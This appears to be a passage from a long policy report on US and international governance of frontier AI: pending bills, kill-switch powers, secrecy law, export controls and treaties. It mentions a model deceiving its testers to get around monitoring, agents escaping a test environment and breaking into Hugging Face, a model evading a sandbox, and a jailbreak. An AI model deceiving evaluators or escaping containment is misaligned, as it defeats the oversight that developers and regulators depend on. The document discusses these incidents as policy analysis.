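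The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, classifies a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model does it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 has almost the same wording. Both exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible, because developers might stop running such tests if they had to report every deception they provoked.

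In the example, the testers were measuring hacking, so the exclusion would probably not apply. But the clause covers only deception of the model's developer. If the testers came from an outside company, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Congress could close that gap by extending the clause to deception of authorised testers.

### Who should test, and who could block

Brundage (2026), with co-authors from more than two dozen institutions, concluded that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Most of the year's proposals are meant to fix this, but they differ on who should check these claims and what should happen to a model that fails.

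Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent AI security review agency that would follow the same process for every developer. It would have new legal powers for emergencies, with remedies proportionate to the problem. Officials who heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak could then have sent the agency the evidence, and would probably have had options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs on June 10, the day after Fable 5 came out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that releases of models failing high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require independent testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to companies with more than $500 million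 in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The tests would cover biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. Two days later, Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market under an export law that does not require such tests.

Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's June proposal leaves out the power to block a model's release. Anthropic's plan would let the government keep the model in the example off the market until the developer had dealt with the deception. Under OpenAI's, the government would know about the deception, but the developer could release the model anyway.

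The July FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors and verifiers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Verification organisations licensed by Commerce would also assess whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

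Under the bill's generous definition of adequate, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. A model that would bring $300 billion in benefits but had a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $200 billion. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, aim for less than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years of running a reactor, and they may not trade adequate protection for cheaper power.

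The July bill would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. The model in the example might not qualify, because the ability to find flaws is not in itself an imminent catastrophic risk.

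The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals only with emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the model for the smallest company covered.

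That is a useful minimum, since a shutdown order has no effect if nobody can carry it out. But the bill aims to stop a dangerous model rather than to find out beforehand whether it deceives its testers. It would also do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Some bills copy nuclear law more closely. According to Biometric Update, a 2025 bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request for a federal evaluation programme, with a role for the energy secretary. Senator Sanders has proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years that MeriTalk likens to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The ban would stop the most dangerous research, but it would not specify how developers should make existing models safe.

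### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. These include the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu said in August should pass this year.

In September, it had seemed that a bipartisan deal might come sooner. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

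By December the debate had moved towards stricter bills. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three serious ones: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by two House Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

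The proposals differ on how a model would get to market. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, based on tests by independent verifiers. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE comes closest to nuclear regulation, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or sold them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve.

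SAFE would handle the model in the example best because evaluators on site could read the logs as well as the test scores, and they would see the model before the developer's own staff relied on it.

Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. His June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, so MONITOR is the least likely to get his signature. A bill that combines an emergency power with incident reporting is probably the most likely, since both parties sponsored bills with those features in July. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised version, and SAFE has one Republican supporter.

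The role of state law may be the hardest point to settle. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework is worth having only if it replaces a costly patchwork of state rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate instead for a federal minimum that states can exceed. The groups also asked that the government, rather than the companies, set the standards.

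### Capture and delay

Critics of a new agency expect the companies it regulates to capture it. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, because one company's unvalidated claims about a competitor's model led to a worldwide shutdown. This is a strong criticism of what happened in June, although Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, had much to lose. Rasser's reply does not show that a permanent agency would resist pressure.

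The nuclear record is mixed. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for a safety inspection, then let the owner run it until February. Workers soon found a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, where only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense.

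Private auditors have a different weakness, because the company they examine pays them. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage bonds from issuers that had hired them. The July FRONTIER Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Having Commerce assign auditors and charge developers a fee would be safer.

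Licensing delays are a problem for both sides of the argument. The NRC took more than three years to review the design of NuScale's small reactor. If a review of a frontier model took that long, developers would release several generations of successors before it ended. Even a quick licensing process could delay tools that defenders need to repair their software.

Supporters of regulation worry that the rules will come too late. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills but point out that most of it, except the power to issue emergency halting orders, would take effect only after 18 months. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network about eight months after a model first beat the institute's easier one. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring incident reports and access for examiners immediately, while giving the agency the 18 months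 to write its technical standards.

A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. No federal statute specifies what those auditors must check or what happens if a model fails.

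## Secrecy and safety research

An outside auditor must know how a developer trained and tested a model to judge it, but a security agency may want to keep those facts secret. US law provides four main ways to keep information secret: ordinary classification, a special regime for nuclear information, secrecy orders on patents, and contracts. None gives officials general power over AI research that a company funds itself.

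### Classified information and Restricted Data

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, allows this only for information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. The order binds officials, as well as contractors who accept secrecy in return for access. An official could therefore classify the government's own test results, or a model that a developer trained for the Pentagon, but not a training method that Anthropic's engineers developed at the company's expense.

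The Atomic Energy Act reaches further, with a category called Restricted Data that covers how to design, make and use atomic weapons, produce plutonium and enriched uranium, and generate energy from those materials. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that this information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Energy Department rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) apply to anyone who generates such information, and presume that new information within the definition is secret until the department's classification director decides whether it is.

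The "born secret" doctrine is a little less automatic than its name suggests. An older version of the rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data*, required the energy secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally and in writing before the department classified a private person's work. The current rules also contain a procedure for private work.

The act could affect AI testing. If a tester asks an unreleased model to design a warhead and gets a correct answer that nobody has published, that answer may be Restricted Data. A tester without a clearance has no lawful way to check it against the real designs. Anthropic has dealt with this problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave it a list of warning signs so that it could build a filter for dangerous conversations without learning the secrets behind them.

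A new hacking technique or training algorithm falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is. Congress would have to pass a new statute to make AI research secret in the same way. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for such a statute, but warns that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before publication. It argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

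### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known legal test of Restricted Data began when Howard Morland, a freelance writer, used public sources to explain how a hydrogen bomb works in an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine. The government asked a federal court to block the article, though the Supreme Court had refused eight years earlier to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

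In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country also needs a large industry to build such a bomb, but thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid some failed approaches. He relied on what he called the "disparity of risk", reasoning that the damage to free speech from wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He also stressed that Congress had passed a statute specifically covering this information, but not one covering the Pentagon Papers.

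Secrecy made the case hard to contest. The editors and Morland refused security clearances because accepting them would have restricted what they could write. As a result, they missed the closed hearing. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they heard there. Then newspapers published the secret information. The government dropped the case during the appeal, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

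Warren's argument about risk would appeal to a judge deciding whether a company could publish a recipe for a catastrophic cyberattack, but the government would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Such details matter much more to debate about AI safety. For example, a researcher who wants to check a developer's claim that a model does not deceive its testers needs to know how the developer tested the model.

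### Patents and contracts

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defence and other agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that the order binds the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention, and that it delays the patent. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes three types of order: one blocks disclosures that would break export law, another treats the contents as classified, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Each lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

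The figures below are the Patent Office's counts, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. They are for fiscal years, which end in September.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in effect | 5,915 | 5,976 | 6,057 | 6,155 | 6,471 |
| New orders | 45 | 61 | 87 | 125 | 356 |
| New orders on private inventors | 21 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 0 |

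The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent lawyer Steve Hansen (2026) reports 6,543 orders in effect for fiscal 2025 and 18 new ones imposed on private inventors. He puts the penalty for disclosure at a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

These orders are a weak tool for controlling AI research because they depend on a patent application. A developer that keeps a training method as a trade secret gives the Patent Office nothing to review. A company that prefers openness can publish first, and Nestor notes that a patent reform in force since 2013 made it easier to do so without losing the right to a patent.

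Inventors who do apply for a patent get little warning that they may receive a secrecy order. The current list of sensitive subjects is classified, and the last version the public can read, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. FAS's *Invention secrecy 2018* calls secrecy orders on private inventors "constitutionally suspect". An inventor can ask for compensation, but a 1980 House report that Nestor quotes found this right "more illusory than real".

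Contracts are the most practical route to secrecy about AI, because they can cover anything the parties agree on. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a company that wants a permit to use Restricted Data to waive claims for compensation over secrecy orders on related patent applications, and to get a signed agreement from everyone it gives access to. Such promises can still bind people after they leave the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had broken a promise to submit it for review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information. Officials could write similar promises into military contracts with AI developers.

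### The case for tighter security

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national-security responsibility rather than "a private business decision". Economic reasoning supports this, because a company that weighs only its own losses from a theft will spend too little on guards, vetting and isolated computers.

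The threat is real. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. That year the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and concluded that a developer would probably need government help to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

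This argument is strongest for weights. They are files that can be guarded, and few safety researchers need their own copy as long as they can run experiments on the model. Research ideas are harder to protect, and hiding them has greater downsides. An engineer can explain a better training method over lunch, so a government that wanted to keep it secret would have to control who works at the company and whom they talk to.

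### Clearances, teams and foreign staff

The rules for private holders of Restricted Data, listed by CustomsMobile, illustrate what such control involves. They cover storage, computers and mobile devices, employees who leave or change jobs, and government inspections. Staff need a clearance, such as the "Q" authorisation, which according to FindLaw normally requires a federal background investigation. These investigations often take months, a long time in a field where a frontier model can become obsolete in a year.

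Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and many AI researchers are not from the United States. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. The National Foundation for American Policy found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies.

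A first degree does not establish citizenship, and some of these people have since become Americans. Still, a clearance requirement would shut out more staff than the deemed-export rule does, because it would also exclude lawful permanent residents. Some of those excluded might work for a foreign competitor, which would defeat part of the requirement's purpose. A developer could lose fewer staff by requiring clearances only for people who handle weights or government secrets.

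Developers could also separate their teams so that each person knows only what their job requires. This limits what one spy can steal, but it can hide a danger from the people closest to it. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the wartime uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know how little enriched uranium could start a chain reaction when mixed with water. They were storing it unsafely, and the army had to let scientists from Los Alamos explain the danger. If an AI developer hid its training methods from its own safety team, the team might likewise miss the cause of a model's deception.

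Whistleblowing would become harder too. An employee who thinks a secret model is dangerous could lawfully tell an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not a newspaper or a university researcher. The loss of protection would be limited, because California's SB 53 protects reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, but not leaks to the press. However, the attorney general's staff might lack the clearance to receive a report. Ordinary contracts can also silence people. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company.

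### Open research and outside testing

Safety researchers want publication because a developer can make mistakes in testing its own models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems that their own tests may have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests and warns that AI* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse.

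Two companies can arrange such an exchange in a few weeks if their models are on sale to everyone. If the models were classified, testers on each side would need clearances and official permission, and outsiders might never see the results. University researchers and small nonprofits would have even less chance of taking part. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises a political version of this objection, warning that treating access to AI as a security matter leaves most people with little influence over the consequences and allows little public debate about them.

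Some secrecy in testing is sensible, because a developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means little. But when everything about a test is secret, outsiders won't notice if it is a bad one. The hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified. In May 2026, *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that TRAINS, a multi-agency federal testing group, had not disclosed its benchmarks either. Officials could publish their methods and past results while keeping the current questions secret.

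Developers can also keep whole models secret, even from the government. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole" and cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing export controls. It wants developers to tell the government about any system that matches or exceeds their best, at any stage of development. That would help officials, but academic critics would learn nothing unless the government shared some of the information.

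### The December 2026 cryptography statement

In July 2026, Anthropic chose to publish two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack endangered any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key.

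Publication let other experts check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because, although a computer can check a proof of it, human experts still have to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hoped that such attacks would make the published research "a lot more robust".

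The companies handled their next discovery very differently. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. They had told the government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

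None of this required a weapon label. Officials could classify their own analysis of the findings, but they had no obvious power to classify the companies' original work. The Atomic Energy Act did not apply, a patent secrecy order would have needed a patent application, and export law mostly exempts published information. The public record shows no order or contract that compelled the companies to stay silent. The companies may have agreed with the government, since both want customers to move to safer encryption before criminals learn to break the old kind.

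Holding back the methods was reasonable. Computer security researchers normally warn a program's maker and wait for a repair before they publish, but this weakness can't be repaired because it follows from a theorem. Every bank, hospital and government office that uses the affected systems has to replace them. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, with all their resources, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace theirs.

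The secrecy caused problems even in its first week. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices of December 2. In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA, acting alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. A bank deciding how quickly to replace its systems had no technical facts to help it judge which notice was right.

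Cleared experts can provide some of the missing scrutiny. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States. But the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it may benefit if some foreign systems stay vulnerable. It had kept a Microsoft Windows flaw secret for years before someone stole and published its tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals used that tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack.

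The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could. To defend their testing, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That warning also implies that secrecy only delays the spread of such knowledge, as it did with the hydrogen bomb article. The companies would have a stronger case for withholding the methods if they committed to publishing them after a set date or a set stage in the move to new encryption.

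### Publication under utility and general-purpose rules

Export licensing involves little public disclosure, and the law generally keeps licence applications confidential. Utility regulation, by contrast, requires electricity companies in much of the country to publish their prices, defend increases at public hearings and file annual accounts that anyone can read. If legislators extended those duties to AI developers, outsiders would learn a lot about prices and outages but little about how a model behaves.

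Nuclear power is a better guide for safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its safety inspection reports, along with notices of accidents and faults at reactors, but it withholds details that would help someone attack a plant. The government keeps bomb designs secret under the same Atomic Energy Act that gives the commission its authority over reactors.

The EU's AI Act and the state laws on frontier models also require developers to publish some information. The EU requires a summary of training content, for example, and California requires a safety framework. The more detailed technical documentation that the EU act requires goes to regulators rather than the public. California lets a developer remove passages from its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information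 it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

That rule would suit the federal review of models before release. The White House has not published the framework for that review. Officials could withhold test questions and attack methods, but they would have to tell the public what they had tested for, whether the model passed, and what kind of information they were withholding.

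## International agreements and allied access

A government's licences and safety duties bind only companies under its jurisdiction, so it needs agreements with other governments to control AI made elsewhere. Each legal category suggests a different kind of agreement. Governments have limited weapons through inspection treaties and groups of supplier countries, connected their postal and telephone services through international unions, and accepted one another's tests of ordinary products.

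### Arms control and inspection

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed before inspections began. The plan never took effect, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

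Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's records with what they measure on site. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how small a loss they have to detect. They still missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, largely because they had visited only the sites Iraq declared.

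Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. But the same chips can be used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers, and a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, add that a deployed model is unlike enriched uranium because hundreds of millions of people depend on it. A government that cuts off access to it pushes those people towards foreign suppliers.

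Inspectors would have to work inside the companies to learn what the chips were doing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult that is even when the company cooperates. METR, an American research organisation, had unusually good access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Inspectors from a rival country would probably see less, and their government would have little reason to accept a conclusion without the evidence.

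Some arms treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have no inspections. The Soviet Union signed that convention in 1972 and kept a large secret biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

A treaty's wording can also leave a loophole. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the Soviet Union stayed within the treaty by developing a missile that left its orbital path before completing a full circle. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a better definition until 1979. An agreement that limited AI models by training compute alone would leave a similar loophole, because developers can improve a model in other ways.

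### Supplier clubs

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. Each member then applies its own export law and decides which licences to grant. Members tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but nobody inspects the buyer. The arrangement is not a treaty and has no penalties.

An export-control group like the Wassenaar Arrangement works best when its members make nearly all of the product. They do make nearly all of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, but China, which is not a member, makes good frontier models. Russia is a member and can block changes to the control lists, because every member must agree to them. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have adopted matching controls on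 some chip and quantum technology without waiting for the whole group.

The arrangement's lists also exclude software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. That exception probably covers most open-weight models. The arrangement's members could coordinate controls on unpublished weights, but they would have to rewrite that basic rule to control published ones.

### Postal and telecommunication unions

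European governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 so that a message could cross a border without a clerk copying it out by hand. It is now called the International Telecommunication Union and coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, does similar work for letters and parcels, and both organizations survived two world wars and the Cold War.

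Neither the Universal Postal Union nor the International Telecommunication Union needs to inspect its members much, because a country notices when its post does not arrive or a foreign transmitter drowns out its radio stations. Members also lose something if they leave. The United States threatened to quit the postal union in 2018 over the low rates it received for delivering foreign parcels, and stayed after winning the right to set its own rates.

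AI services give governments much less reason to cooperate in this way. A telephone is useless unless it can connect to others, but a French hospital can use an American model without a link to a Chinese one. A hidden danger in a model also does not cause interference that a neighbour would notice.

The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union allows a member to suspend international service but requires it to notify the other members immediately. That clause probably does not cover a hosted AI model, but a similar promise among allies would suit AI well. It would not have stopped Washington from acting in June 2026, but it would have given hospitals and banks an official explanation and someone to contact.

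### Recognition of one another's tests

Mutual recognition saves a manufacturer from repeating the same test in every market. European and American regulators, for example, rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. Each has to trust the other's inspectors, but their laws do not need to be identical.

That trust can disappear quickly. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. The European regulator then reviewed the redesign itself and cleared the plane about ten weeks after the American regulator did.

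Mutual recognition fits ordinary commercial AI best of the four kinds of agreement. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, another paper from the same institute, compares nine areas of AI policy on questions such as whether harm crosses borders and whether companies can escape a rule by moving. It finds strong benefits from international work on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and oversight of companies that rent out computing power. It finds lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution, which supporters of the weapon label put near the centre of their plans.

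The obstacle is that governments test for different things. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, China requires a security assessment and an official filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and more than 700 large models had been filed by the end of 2025. But the Chinese process also controls political content, which no American agency could accept as a safety standard. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports 49 standards for particular sectors, such as smart cities, and 29 on general subjects, including security and trustworthiness. A shared standard for managing a city's traffic data would not help either government determine whether a model deceives its testers.

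Allied governments can also test the same model and still act separately. The US and British governments both examined Fable 5 before its release, but the US government issued its order without consulting its allies.

### How allies responded in June 2026

Commerce's order reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, and by the end of the weekend European politicians were calling it a "kill switch". Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model that a foreign government had just switched off. Édouard Philippe, another French presidential candidate, made the utility argument, calling AI infrastructure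 as essential as electricity.

Politicians used the order to support plans they already had. The European Commission had proposed a package on chips, cloud computing and AI earlier that month, and Canada had published an AI strategy promising more choice of suppliers. Foreign developers used the order to promote their models. China's Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders, while the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Training such a model takes longer than a day, so the order affected the marketing rather than the products.

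In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the order was not deliberately aimed at Europe. He had earlier attacked it for sorting people by nationality instead of by threat, since it denied the models to a French engineer protecting a power grid but not to an American criminal. But he thinks this distinction came from the law. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When that failed, export control was the only power they could use immediately, and it applies to foreign persons. The models then became unavailable in the United States as well as in France.

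This is convincing about the order of June 12 but less so about the second letter, which let chosen US organisations use Mythos 5 again. For four days, until Commerce lifted the controls, an American power company on the list could use the model to search its systems for flaws, while a French one needed a licence to do the same. Europeans had feared this kind of preference.

The case for sovereignty does not depend on American motives. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says Washington has shown that it can use access to AI as a foreign policy tool without warning. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, but he rejects the claim that Europe is better off without the models, because its banks and hospitals need them to find weaknesses before attackers do. He is right about the short term, because even if Europe pays for data centres and for developers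 such as France's Mistral, replacing the best American models will take years.

Arms law already eases access for some allies. Since 2024, approved companies in Britain and Australia have been able to receive many US defense articles without individual licences, and Canada has had its own exemption for much longer. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce never enforced, also offered easier terms to 18 close partners. A hospital in Lyon would benefit from neither arrangement today. The EU's AI Act would not help the hospital either, because it sets conditions for selling a model in Europe but does not require an American company to keep supplying one.

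### Open-weight models beyond US control

The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Anyone who downloaded them can run the model without seeking approval from the US or Chinese government.

The United States can still restrict the use of such models at home. Axios reports that officials have considered making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. They have also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special licensing rules. These measures might protect American networks from a badly secured model, but they would not stop a criminal in a third country from using Kimi to attack those networks.

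American restrictions may also encourage the use of models that the US cannot restrict. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. They attribute the growth partly to US chip controls, which pushed Chinese companies to make cheaper models and give them away. Price probably matters more, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses. But a foreign government that wants a model nobody can switch off has good reason to choose one it can download. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have both built national models on Alibaba's Qwen.

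Open weights have defensive uses too. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company investigated with GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models were less useful. It also reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, got around a sandbox, or closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

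The case for a weapon label is weaker if only the United States applies it. Strict controls on American model weights could delay foreign rivals, but they could not stop a dangerous capability from spreading once a Chinese developer such as Moonshot or Z.ai had published a model with it. Only the Chinese government could order those developers to withhold their weights, and the United States could not rely on that without China's agreement.

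### Whether a weapon label helps with China

The United States and China have agreed to little so far. At a summit in September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would count. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses the term AI.

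Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither country can check whether the other complies, since an outsider cannot tell how carefully an officer considered a computer's advice.

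Negotiators can build on parts of China's public position. *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and could threaten human survival. The essay blames the lack of cooperation on countries that impose unilateral export controls and form "small circles" outside the United Nations. It says this has stalled work on military AI and joint risk assessment. It also complains that countries have no basis for recognising one another's standards for auditing algorithms.

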